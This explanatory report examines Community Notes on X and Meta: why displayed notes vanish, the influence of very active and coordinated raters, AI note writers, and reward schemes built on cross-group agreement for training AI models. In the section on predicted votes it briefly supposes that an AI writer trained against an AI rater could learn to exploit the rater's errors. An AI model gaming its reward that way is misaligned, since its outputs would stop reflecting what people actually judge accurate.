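| General | +0.139 | +0.287 | +0.070 |
| Dissimilar to the author | −0.032 | −0.083 | −0.011 |
| Everyone | +0.255 | +0.503 | +0.154 |

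Notes that later disappeared gained more net support after display than notes that stayed up, partly because they received many more ratings of every kind, which widens any gap between "helpful" and "not helpful" votes. But dissimilar raters turned against them, adding about one extra "not helpful" vote every three hours. For each of those votes, the other two groups together added about seven favourable ones. A majority vote would have kept such notes on display, but under bridging a few rejections from dissimilar raters can outweigh that support.

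Chuai and colleagues tested this explanation by rerunning X's algorithm without some of the ratings. When they removed the ratings that both similar and dissimilar raters gave after the notes appeared, the vanished notes' scores rose substantially and the stable notes' scores fell slightly. Removing only the dissimilar raters' ratings raised scores in both groups, most of all for the vanished notes.

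This is good evidence that dissimilar raters brought the notes down, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to. Leaving out the harshest critics would raise almost any note's score, and bridging is supposed to require their approval. The researchers also report changes in scores, not how many notes would have stayed up.

### Which labels disappear

Notes on political posts had 18% higher odds of disappearing than notes on other posts, and notes on health posts had 17% higher odds. The odds were 20% lower for notes on posts about the economy and 31% lower for notes on posts about science. Notes on posts with an image or a video were also less likely to disappear. These differences are modest. If a typical note has a 30% chance of disappearing, 18% higher odds raise that chance to about 34%.

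Notes were also less stable on posts by influential authors. The odds of a note disappearing were 22% higher on posts from verified accounts, and notes disappeared more often on posts from older accounts and accounts with more followers. A missing label is likely to matter most on these posts because so many people see them.

Notes on posts by left-leaning authors disappeared more often than notes on posts by right-leaning authors. After display, the split between similar and dissimilar raters was also especially wide for left-leaning authors and for political posts. Left-leaning raters may have defended their side more actively, or the notes on left-leaning posts may have been weaker to begin with. The study did not measure the accuracy of the notes, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

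### The influence of very active raters

A small number of people supply most of the ratings that decide these outcomes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people, from January 2021 to 2 December 2025. The most active 20% of raters gave about 80% of the ratings. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and close to 1 if one person gives all the ratings, was 0.78. It rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.81 in 2023 and has been 0.79 since, so activity has not become more concentrated recently.

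Active raters also return to the same authors. In a subset of 18 million ratings on posts by authors with a known party leaning, the number of different authors a person rated levelled off at around 430. When the researchers shuffled the authors at random, the number levelled off at 970.

The researchers then estimated each rater's politics from these ratings. They treated approving a correction to a Republican's post as a sign of opposing Republicans, and rejecting it as a sign of supporting them. The most active tenth of raters split into two much more distinct camps than the least active tenth did, and leaned Republican overall. But under this measure, raters can look biased because of which notes they choose to rate. Someone who rates only notes on Republicans' posts, and approves only accurate ones, would look like a committed Democrat.

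Nudo and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the most active raters by deleting their ratings and running X's public code again. Without the top ten, 4,587 of the 152,565 shown notes (3.0%) lost that status, and 7,768 notes were no longer rated "not helpful". Removing the top 10,000 had a larger effect. Only 69% of the notes rated "not helpful" in either the original run or the new one had that rating in both.

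Ten thousand people are about 0.8% of all raters, which is still a small group. The paper gives this share as roughly 0.008%, a hundred times too low, apparently because the researchers added a percent sign to a fraction without multiplying it by 100.

The 4,587 notes lost their status when the ten raters' contributions were left out, so those contributions had helped to keep the notes up. This does not show that ten people can remove thousands of labels at will, but much of the agreement may depend on very active raters. The researchers also did not compare this with deleting the same number of ratings at random. Some notes have barely enough ratings to qualify, so losing any one rating could change the result.

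The simulation also ran without the rule that locks a note's status after two weeks, so old notes could change too. It therefore measures how heavily the results depend on a few people, and can't be used to update the 30.2% figure.

Nudo and colleagues suggest capping how much each person can contribute or giving very active raters less weight. Either would reduce their influence, but many notes already fail for lack of ratings. A cap could worsen that shortage unless other people rated more, but De la Fuente and colleagues found that the numbers of ratings and active raters had stayed roughly flat for two years.

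### Organised rating

The Telegram appeal against the note on Jacqueline Kennedy was one of many attempts to get notes removed. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, found at least twenty other cases in which the same channel or another, called The General, asked subscribers to rate notes on their posts as unhelpful. It reports the outcome only for the Kennedy note, so it's unclear how often the appeals worked.

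More evidence of an effect comes from the 2024 UK election. Indicator identified five accounts that worked to remove notes from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election. The five accounts wrote notes arguing that the posts needed no correction, sometimes with identical wording, and voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. An unusually high share of the corrective notes later lost their status. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts.

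Some of the notes would probably have disappeared anyway, since notes on political posts and verified accounts are generally less stable. Five accounts can still matter on a note with few ratings. They would make up more than a fifth of 23 raters, the median for human-written notes in one study. A prime minister's posts probably attract many more raters, which would make five votes less important.

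Other accusations have less evidence behind them. The Federalist (2024), a conservative outlet, reported that a user of a Discord server for Kamala Harris's campaign wanted volunteers to "block" notes they disliked. The message doesn't show that any note disappeared as a result. Elon Musk has also said notes are "being gamed", according to Indicator (2025).

### Revision or erosion?

A label may disappear for good reason. A note on a breaking story can turn out to be wrong, or contributors may decide that the post was an obvious joke and needed no note. Indicator writes that even the five pro-Conservative accounts were not always wrong in their arguments. If ratings could not remove a note once it was shown, early mistakes would stay up.

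Chance also removes some labels. A score based on ten or twenty ratings is a rough estimate, and X displays a note once the estimate is high enough. Some notes qualify because their first raters happened to be generous. Later ratings bring the score down, even if everyone rates honestly. The vanished notes had lower and more polarised scores than the stable ones, but honest correction and partisan hostility could both produce that pattern.

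Chuai and colleagues think most disappearances have more to do with polarised or strategic rating than with poor notes. They point out that earlier research found shown notes were high quality. If 97% of shown notes were accurate, as in the study of COVID-19 vaccine notes, and all of the inaccurate 3% disappeared, inaccurate notes would account for only about a tenth of the disappearances. But that study covered one subject, and an accurate note can still be unnecessary or unclear.

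The researchers also found that after display, dissimilar raters became more negative about notes that cited high-quality sources. They also became more negative about notes that cited left-leaning or politically neutral sources, but showed no clear change for right-leaning ones. This would be surprising if these raters were mainly weeding out poorly sourced notes, although a note can cite an excellent source and misrepresent it.

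The researchers say their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. A more direct test would give fact-checkers a random mix of stable and vanished notes without telling them which were which. If the vanished notes were about as accurate and necessary as the stable ones, the case for erosion would be much stronger.

**Revision on Meta's platforms.** Meta makes it harder for contributors to correct themselves. It says they currently cannot change or withdraw a rating, so someone who learns that a note was wrong can only hope that new raters outvote the old ones. The author of a post can request another review of the note by different contributors. The note stays up during the review and disappears if those contributors agree that it is unhelpful. A note can also disappear, regardless of its quality, because its writer deleted it or left the programme.

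### What the Oversight Board advised

Meta asked its Oversight Board which countries to leave out if it expanded notes beyond the United States. In its March 2026 opinion, the Board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion. The Board had no detailed data from Meta's programme and relied mostly on research about X.

The Board identified a weakness in the two weeks before a note's status locks, when a coordinated group could keep voting against the note. It cited simulations in which 5 to 20% of raters, acting in bad faith, could suppress accurate notes. Meta told the Board it had detected no gaming so far. Its defences include requirements for account age and phone numbers, and it admits people from the waiting list gradually and at random. The Board said it could not tell whether these measures were adequate.

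Its advice depends on the conditions in each country:

| Conditions in the country | The Board's advice |
|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave out until Meta has shown that it can protect contributors' identities |
| History of large disinformation networks | Leave out until tests show that the safeguards work |
| Crisis or protracted conflict | Do not introduce notes |
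| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave out |
| Major election with serious risks that Meta can't contain | Do not introduce notes before or during the election |
| Languages that Meta can't adequately support | Delay |
| Violent divisions that don't follow a single line | Use extreme caution and test in more familiar settings first |

The last row concerns the risk of publishing harmful notes rather than losing good ones. Because X's algorithm accounts for only one line of disagreement, two large opposing groups that share a prejudice could get a hostile note about a minority published. The Board said a consortium of South Asian organisations had presented some evidence that majority groups dominate notes in India, but the Board was unsure how far this applied elsewhere. Experts told the Board that an algorithm could account for several lines of disagreement at once.

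The Board cited an analysis of five accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots in the United Kingdom. Only one of their 1,060 posts from the height of the riots received a note.

The Board told Meta to give more weight to harm notes might cause, such as exposing a contributor to retaliation, than to harm they might fail to prevent. It also asked Meta to provide the criteria behind its decisions and evidence of how it had applied them every six months during the initial expansion.

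Meta agreed only "in part". In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, the company said it intended to update the Board on its progress and on any criteria it considered, but it did not commit to the six-month schedule.

Three months later, Meta began a test in Latin America that includes Nicaragua and Venezuela. Freedom House, one of the sources the Board recommended for judging repression, has rated both countries "Not Free". People can already sign up there as contributors, although Meta is not yet publishing notes and can therefore argue that the programme has not launched. The Board's concern about retaliation applies to anyone who writes or rates a note, whether or not the public can see it.

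Fact-checking continues during Meta's test of Community Notes in Latin America. Loupia (2026) reports in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* that LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, has asked Meta not to use the test to replace their work. Mündges notes that Meta has not said how much evidence of coordinated rating would lead its safety teams to step in.

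## Can AI note writers make the system faster and wider?

On X, most of the delay in labeling a post occurs before anyone proposes a note, and many misleading posts never get a proposed note. Software could help with both problems because it can read thousands of posts a day. In September 2025, X admitted the first AI note writer, an automated account that proposes notes for human raters to judge. A year later, according to Miller and colleagues, X was showing 86% more notes a day.

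Miller and colleagues run the programme they assess and built its largest AI writer. But X's data are public, and outsiders have independently found similar figures for that writer's output and success rate.

### How an AI writer gets in

Anyone can run an AI note writer through X's public interface, using an account that is not already a contributor. The interface supplies the feeds of candidate posts described earlier. A post needs several requests for a note to enter the Small or Large feed, one to enter XL, and only a weaker signal to enter XXL. A new writer sees only the Small feed and has to earn access to the others.

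Before raters see any of its notes, an AI writer must pass an admission test on its 50 most recent attempts. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an automated check for harassment. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past ratings to predict whether people will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the attempts must score above the 20th percentile of shown notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. None of these checks establishes whether a note is true. Of 65 accounts that began the test, 32 went on to submit notes for rating, and 19 were still active in June 2026.

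X then limits how many notes the writer can propose each day, based on its hit rate:

hit rate = (shown notes − notes rated "not helpful") / all notes

A hit rate of 5% allows 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. The average human writer has a hit rate of about 1.4% and would usually get the minimum of five a day under this rule. In the main 14-day calculation, X leaves out notes with too few ratings so that writers don't lose quota for choosing obscure posts, but deadlocked notes still count against them.

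From this point on, an AI note goes through the same process as any other. Human raters see that software wrote it, and their ratings determine whether it appears.

### How the Community Writer works

X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, runs under several accounts and uses open-source code. It first uses a model to predict which posts will get a shown note, from signals such as the post's views and the record of notes on its author's earlier posts. In the XXL feed, this model discards 83% of posts but keeps about three-quarters of those on which a person wrote a successful note.

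Two language models then research each remaining post. One is a standard version of Grok, and the other, CN Grok, has had extra training on Community Notes data. Both can search the web and X, and either can decline to write. Each produces up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks each model's best draft.

The drafts next go through several filters. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed, to avoid repeating mistakes. A third checks screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says a video is old, for example, the source must contain the same video.

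In June 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and proposed notes on about 40,000 posts, and X showed notes on about 3,600 of those posts. Once a note has three ratings, another model checks every minute how raters on each side are responding and deletes the note if it is unlikely to be shown.

This saves raters a lot of work. The Community Writer produced 52% of shown notes that month but received 22% of all ratings, so each of its shown notes took about a quarter as many ratings as one from other writers. Some of the saving comes from deleting notes early rather than from writing better ones, and a few of the deleted notes might have recovered.

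### How much wider is coverage?

The 86% increase compares the four weeks before AI writers arrived with four weeks in August and September 2026, and it includes notes by people. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts running the Community Writer wrote 55% of all shown notes in September. If X showed 100 notes a day before, it now shows 186, about 102 from the Community Writer and 84 from all other writers. Notes from all other writers have therefore fallen by about 16%, even though they now include notes from other AI writers. This estimate is rough because the two sources cover slightly different dates.

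Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work. In June, 42% of posts with a shown note had no human proposal. They infer that people saw the AI note, liked it and chose not to write another. But some of those people might have written a note if the AI had not written one first. The AI writers have clearly increased the total, though by less than their own output.

AI note writers also can't easily reach some posts. Even the XXL feed contained only 73% of the posts on which people wrote a successful note, and AI writers proposed no note on 30% of the posts with a shown note.

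If coverage of misleading posts also rose by 86%, from 10% to 18.6%, then by the earlier formula notes now prevent about 2.1% of reposts instead of 1.2%. The increase has probably been uneven across subjects. Most of the false claims about the 2026 midterms that NewsGuard sampled had no note, although AI writers were producing more than half of all shown notes by then.

### Which part is faster?

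AI notes do not get through the rating stage any faster than human notes. In data from R Street Institute, the median time to a verdict did not differ significantly between the two. Among notes that received a verdict, 12.7% of AI notes received it within two hours, compared with 16.3% of human notes.

Any gain in speed therefore has to come from noticing posts and writing notes faster. On posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

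An independent test had the opposite result. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. On posts where both the AI writer and people proposed notes, 66% of the human notes came first. People could write a note as soon as they saw a post, but the interface offered a post to the AI writer only after enough users had flagged it.

Access to the larger feeds reduces this handicap but doesn't remove it. The table shows how old posts were when they reached each feed in June, and how the Community Writer's notes on them fared:

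| Feed | Posts per day | Median age on arrival | Posts with a proposed note | Posts with a shown note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 8,981 | 946 |

About 70% of the Community Writer's successes came from the first three feeds, which all depend on explicit requests. If the posts it chose were typical of those feeds, it often had to wait nine or ten hours for a post to arrive, longer than raters usually take afterwards. AI reduces the time spent writing notes but still relies on users to notice most of the posts.

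View counts also suggest a modest gain. The Community Writer wrote 52% of shown notes and received 55% of all views of shown notes, or about 13% more views per note than other writers. A note that appears earlier gets more views, which could explain the difference, but so could choosing more popular posts.

### Do raters prefer AI notes?

In R Street's data, X showed 18.0% of the notes by 24 AI writers and 8.9% of those by people. The gap was wider for political notes, at 15.8% against 5.7%. AI notes also needed fewer ratings for each note shown, 304 compared with 908 for notes by people.

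Some of this advantage comes from the way the groups are compared. People can write notes defending a post, but AI writers can't, and X never shows these notes. Leaving them out raises the human rate to 10.9%. AI writers also choose posts on which they expect to succeed. The difference in ratings arises because AI notes succeed about twice as often and each receives about a third fewer ratings. Notes on less popular posts would also receive fewer ratings, whoever wrote them.

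The advantage may have shrunk since. By June, the Community Writer succeeded on only about 9% of the posts where it proposed a note. Deleting weak notes raises a writer's success rate in any count that omits deleted notes, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. DiResta counts deleted notes and also finds a rate of about 9%, which is similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers.

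Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same posts. Their AI note writer used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide whether a note was needed and to write it. It proposed 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 on the same posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes. But the AI notes usually arrived later and had fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for the human notes.

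To reduce the effect of timing, the researchers looked at 108,169 individual ratings, scored from 0 to 1. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral raters and 0.09 higher among left-leaning ones, but only 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. In the earlier simplified model, the gains among left- and right-leaning raters would together raise the note intercept by only about 0.05.

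Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes had a mean score of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The AI notes were slightly more likely to pass the display threshold, but that difference was not statistically significant. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time.

Raters gave AI notes more credit than human notes for their sources and neutral language. Their main complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary, often because the AI had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. On posts with both kinds of note, raters called the note unnecessary in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes.

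### Could better use of raters double the output?

R Street projects that more ratings could double the number of AI notes shown, but the projection leaves out deadlocked notes. With those included, the increase is closer to a third.

Even so, giving each of the 7,040 under-rated AI notes another 55 ratings, the average for an AI note, would take only about 390,000 ratings, just over 1% of the 33.6 million ratings on all notes in the study. The problem for these notes is therefore less the total number of ratings than how raters distribute them across notes.

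R Street recommends sending raters first to notes by writers with a good record. Miller and colleagues report that X already does some of this by giving its best writers priority in the notifications it sends to raters. Volunteers can still ignore a notification, and they tend to skip claims that are hard to check.

### What happens to contested claims?

The quota system gives AI writers a strong reason to avoid such claims. Suppose a writer covers only scams, where 20% of its notes succeed and raters reject none. Its limit is 500 notes a day, and X shows 100 of them. If the writer moves half its notes to politics, where 5% succeed, its hit rate falls to 12.5% and its limit to 125 notes a day. X then shows about 16 notes a day, so the writer loses most of its successful scam notes by also covering politics.

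The Community Writer's choice of posts has the same bias. Its model selects posts that are likely to get a shown note, so a false claim that always splits raters is a poor candidate, however harmful it is. The success of AI notes on politics suggests that writers haven't abandoned the subject, but they may be choosing the easier political claims. X could weaken the incentive by calculating a separate quota for each subject.

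An AI writer that covers a contested subject runs into other problems too. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes one she made for the US elections. It monitors requests for notes, and several models choose posts, draft corrections and check each other's work. She approves each note before submitting it.

Finding evidence has been harder than she expected. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and officials often post explanations on social networks that her software can't read. The software can use that information only after a journalist or fact-checker publishes it elsewhere. When a rumour is new, somebody who knows the circumstances first has to find out what happened, and election officials have little time for this on election day. AI can draft the correction quickly, but only after that work is done.

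An accurate, neutral note may then fail anyway, as those on the Los Angeles vote count did.

Supernotes, a method by De and colleagues (2025), uses AI to combine several proposed notes into one with broader appeal, so it addresses disagreement rather than a shortage of notes. According to Miller and colleagues, its developers tested it on recruited participants, not on X. Li and Bakker warn that people in such studies may respond partly to what they think the researchers want.

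Supernotes might succeed where a correction failed because every version was clumsy or incomplete. But most posts with notes have only one or two, so there is often little to combine. Supernotes also seem unlikely to settle a case like Los Angeles, where raters had already seen dozens of versions of the same correction.

### Who writes the notes now?

A few people now produce much of the programme's output through AI accounts. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that one automated account published 1,143 notes between September and mid-November 2025. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of all shown notes, according to Indicator, which described the people running the AI accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

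R Street likewise attributed the most productive AI writers to small operators, often individuals, although it acknowledged that it couldn't tell who ran the accounts. X's later disclosures showed that the company itself ran the accounts that wrote most of the published AI notes. In September 2026, X's six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes.

Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface, quotas and scoring as its competitors. But DiResta points out that X can use Grok and search its own platform without paying, while outsiders have to buy access. X also prohibits developers from using its content to train a foundation model, which seems to rule out an independent equivalent of CN Grok. Outsiders are therefore at a disadvantage even under the same rules, and a programme meant to take decisions about misinformation away from X now depends on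 X for most of the notes it shows.

The raters limit that power, since X's accounts can't approve their own notes. But the company's models decide which claims get a draft and how the correction frames them. Raters would have trouble noticing a consistent gap in the models' coverage, because they can only judge the notes they see.

Many human writers were already leaving before AI writers arrived. Indicator found that 67% of people who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025.

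New writers whose first note is published are 5% more likely to write a second, according to Indicator's comparison of first notes that scored just above the display threshold with those that fell just short. If AI notes take up raters' attention and fewer human notes are published, more newcomers will miss that encouragement. So far, though, the evidence that AI is driving human writers away is weak. The effect is small, and in R Street's data people continued to write between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew.

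Losing human writers would matter most for new events and subjects that need local knowledge, where Miller and colleagues say people often do best. It could also leave fewer raters, because AI writers can't rate notes and some people who stop writing may stop rating too.

### Could predicted votes replace the wait?

A model that predicted raters' votes could remove several hours of delay. The Community Writer already uses such predictions to filter its drafts and delete failing notes. R Street proposes adding AI raters, with different models trained to represent different political perspectives. The AI raters would assess notes first so that promising ones reached people sooner. X would label their ratings, give them less weight than human ones and check them regularly for bias.

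Today's filters are not accurate enough to determine which notes appear. Every note the Community Writer proposes has passed them, yet only about one in eleven of the posts it proposes notes for ends up with a shown note. If X displayed all these notes immediately, most would lack the agreement the programme requires. Some notes fail only because too few people rate them. X could require a higher predicted score, but that would reduce coverage, probably most on subjects where raters' judgments are hard to predict.

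AI raters might also share the AI writers' mistakes. CJR found an AI note stating that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, when he was serving his second term. Human raters kept the note from appearing, but a model with the same outdated information might have approved it. An AI writer trained to satisfy an AI rater could also learn to exploit the rater's errors without persuading any people.

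Predicted votes could speed up labels and help notes that get too few ratings, but even perfect predictions would not resolve a deadlock on the most divisive claims. If one camp is going to reject the correction to a false election claim, an accurate model of that camp will predict the rejection, and the correction will still fail to reach consensus.

The crowd's remaining authority would depend on how X used the predictions. If the predictions only determined which notes people rated first, the crowd would still decide which notes appeared. If they counted as votes, a note could appear before anyone from the opposing camp had read it. X would then be treating the camp's past ratings as approval of the new note, and the company that trained the model would help decide whether the note appeared as well as help write it. People who accept notes because their own side approved them might not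 trust a simulation of their side.

X would still need human ratings to detect when the model's predictions were wrong. Raters change their minds as evidence emerges and political loyalties shift, and a model trained on last year's votes would miss these changes. People would have to keep rating a random sample of notes, including those the model was most confident about.

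## What happens if agreement across groups is used to train AI models?

Most of the evidence on training AI models with cross-group agreement comes from simulated raters, paid participants in studies and X's own note writer.

### How ordinary training combines ratings

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to raters' choices between pairs of answers, with a formula such as this:

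chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and the further A is ahead, the closer the result gets to 100%. Developers then adjust the AI model to maximise:

average reward − β × distance from the original model

The second term keeps the model from changing too much in pursuit of a high score. A smaller β allows larger changes.

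This procedure treats all raters as one population. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the fitted reward model reproduces an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. They tested this by having GPT-4 simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model correctly predicted 71.6% of its choices but only 42.0% of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance.

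Pooling ratings differs from taking a majority vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that compares training methods with voting rules. If developers had unlimited comparisons and could give every answer its own score, ordinary training would rank answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a random alternative. This ranking favours answers that most people find acceptable.

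Suppose 60% of raters rank four answers in the order A, C, D, B, and the other 40% rank them B, C, D, A. A and B are the favourites of the two camps, C is a sensible compromise, and D is a vague answer. The table shows how often each answer beats a random alternative:

| Answer | Larger camp | Smaller camp | All raters | Worst-off camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
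| C | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| D | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Ordinary training would give C the highest score, even though 60% of raters prefer A to C. A would overtake C only if the larger camp grew to more than two-thirds of raters. But many developers first reduce the ratings on each pair of answers to the majority's preference. A then wins even at 60%, because it beats every other answer. A rule based on the worst-off camp picks C however large the majority is.

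The Borda score also depends on which answers are compared. Without D, A would score 60% and C only 50%. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies of an answer can distort rewards in a similar way, and language models produce many paraphrases.

### Two rewards for agreement

Max-min training, which Chakraborty and colleagues propose, extends the idea of ranking notes by their lowest approval rate. The AI model maximises:

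lowest average reward in any group − β × distance from the original model

Each group has its own reward model. At every step, the software finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the AI model to increase that group's reward. If nobody knows who belongs to which group, the software can infer it from the ratings. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the reward models and repeats. In tests with two simulated groups, this method sorted every rater correctly after four rounds.

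The results were good, but in at least one experiment the groups' preferences conflicted only mildly. In it, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but wordy reviews, and max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when pleasing one group means displeasing another.

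In a larger experiment, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original model. By the minority's standards, a model trained in the ordinary way on data where the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1 won 45.1% of the comparisons, while the max-min model won 60.0%. The max-min model also won slightly more often by the majority's standards, at 57.5% compared with 55.1%. *MPO* (2025) points out that max-min training can be unstable when groups compete, and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

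Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose a reward based on bridging. The team, which includes members of X's Community Notes staff, calls the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a new note, and the software would work out what those ratings imply:

reward = note intercept calculated from the predicted ratings

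An AI writer would then train towards a high intercept. Li and colleagues propose this as research and report no training results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a reward based on citations of scientific papers, which measures popularity in a community rather than agreement between opponents.

The two rewards can rank answers differently. Suppose a user asks about a false claim like the one about the Los Angeles vote count, and 95% of one camp but only 10% of the other approve of an accurate answer. A vague answer, which says only that people dispute the count, is approved by 40% of each camp. Max-min training scores the vague answer higher because its lowest approval rate in either camp is 40%, compared with 10% for the accurate answer.

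In the simplified model used earlier for Notes A to D, the accurate answer has the higher intercept (0.225 against 0.10), because the intercept depends on the average of the two camps. But neither answer reaches X's display threshold of 0.40, so a reward based only on whether an answer passed would score them as equally bad.

### What researchers and X have built

An early system from DeepMind used predicted agreement to choose between drafts. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups of people in the UK to write down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model read a group's opinions and drafted 16 statements that its members might all accept. A reward model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft, given what that person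 had written. The software then picked the draft with the highest score for the group, using a formula from welfare economics:

group score = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

Here u is one person's predicted agreement. If α is 0, the group score is a plain average. As α rises, the least satisfied people count for more, until only the lowest value matters. A statement with values of 7, 7, 7 and 2 has a higher average than one with 5, 5, 5 and 5, but its lowest value is worse.

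The main version used the plain average. In 40.8% of cases where a question had divided a group, it produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. In 65% of comparisons, people preferred their favourite of its statements to their favourite opinion by another member, although members had not written their opinions to win agreement.

The statements reflected members' particular opinions rather than just generalities. When the software secretly left out some members' opinions, those members rated their agreement with the result 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale.

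Changing α made no reliable difference, even for the least satisfied member. The choice between an average and a max-min rule may therefore matter little in groups of four or five people discussing policy, though it could matter more between large camps that reject each other's facts. The training also did not target factual accuracy, so a statement could be wrong even if everyone in the group liked it.

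X has since trained CN Grok, one of the two models that draft notes for its Community Writer, on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues write that this training "uses inputs about what people previously found helpful". That description does not specify whether the reward was the note intercept that Li and colleagues proposed. CN Grok needs a shorter prompt than standard Grok because it has already been trained to research and write notes.

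The filter that predicts whether raters will find a draft helpful is also a specially trained version of Grok. The Community Writer collects five predictions for each draft and uses a lower threshold when more users have asked for a note.

Miller and colleagues report results only for the Community Writer as a whole, so the effect of CN Grok's special training is unknown. X may have the data to measure it, because on a random 10% of posts the Community Writer could submit a note from standard Grok alongside the one from CN Grok.

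### Where delay still matters

Developers can collect ratings before training begins, so a typical delay of 15 hours would hardly matter. They could even wait the two weeks until a note's status locks to avoid training on labels that later disappear.

Delay becomes a problem when facts change. Raters may approve an answer about who holds a public office that may be out of date by the time a model has learned it. X publishes the status of notes with a 48-hour delay. The Community Writer partly avoids the problem by giving one of its filters the latest results of its own notes, which also removes the need to retrain the model.

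Delays also add up over repeated rounds of training. A reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those people have rated, and a newly trained AI model may write differently, so people may need to rate its answers too. Bakker and colleagues trained their model in two rounds and collected new ratings along the way. If raters needed a week to reach agreement in each round, ten rounds would add ten weeks.

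A few very active people could dominate the training data, as they dominate the ratings on X. A developer who pays raters can prevent this by collecting the same number of answers from each person, but one comparison per person is too few. If half of all raters choose answer A, the raters may all be indifferent, or they may form two equal camps with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart.

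### When agreement is rare

Waiting does less to solve the problem of rarity. Suppose raters assess 1,000 answers from a chatbot, and an answer passes only if both camps approve of it:

| Subject | Answers | Share that pass | Passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontested | 600 | 16% | 96 |
| Contested | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

The overall pass rate of 10% is similar to that of notes on X. But contested subjects account for 40% of all answers and only 4% of those that passed. A developer who trained only on passing answers would have four examples of how to handle a contested question.

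Adding the failed answers helps less than one might expect. Suppose half of the answers on each kind of subject are accurate and only accurate answers pass. On uncontested subjects, 204 of the 504 failed answers are accurate, so a failure lowers the chance that an answer is accurate from 50% to 40%. On contested subjects, 196 of the 396 failed answers are accurate, so the chance falls only to 49.5%, and a failure is almost no evidence about accuracy, much like a missing label on a political post.

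The shortage also affects how the AI model learns to choose between answers. If every answer to a question fails, the model can't learn from the pass mark which one to prefer. Suppose the 1,000 answers include four for each question, and each answer passes or fails independently. About 75 of the 150 uncontested questions would have at least one passing answer, but at most four of the 100 contested ones would. On the remaining 96 or more contested questions, the model would have to rely on what it had learned elsewhere.

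### What the model may learn instead

Li and colleagues expect a model trained only for a high predicted intercept to settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research. Critics of the Borda rule have long made a similar complaint about that rule, so ordinary training may already push models in this direction.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) uses 84 prompts to compare a language model before and after ordinary alignment training. Before training, an internal score linked to partisanship ranged from −0.5 to 1.25, and the model sided sometimes with the left and sometimes with the right. After training, the scores fell within a narrow band, and the model typically called an issue complex and listed several perspectives. The researchers calibrated the score on the trained model, so it may not measure partisanship in the model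 before alignment training.

A list of perspectives can be a good answer to a question about values, but it is a poor answer to a factual question such as whether a candidate received any votes. This research includes no comparable measurement of a model trained on agreement across groups.

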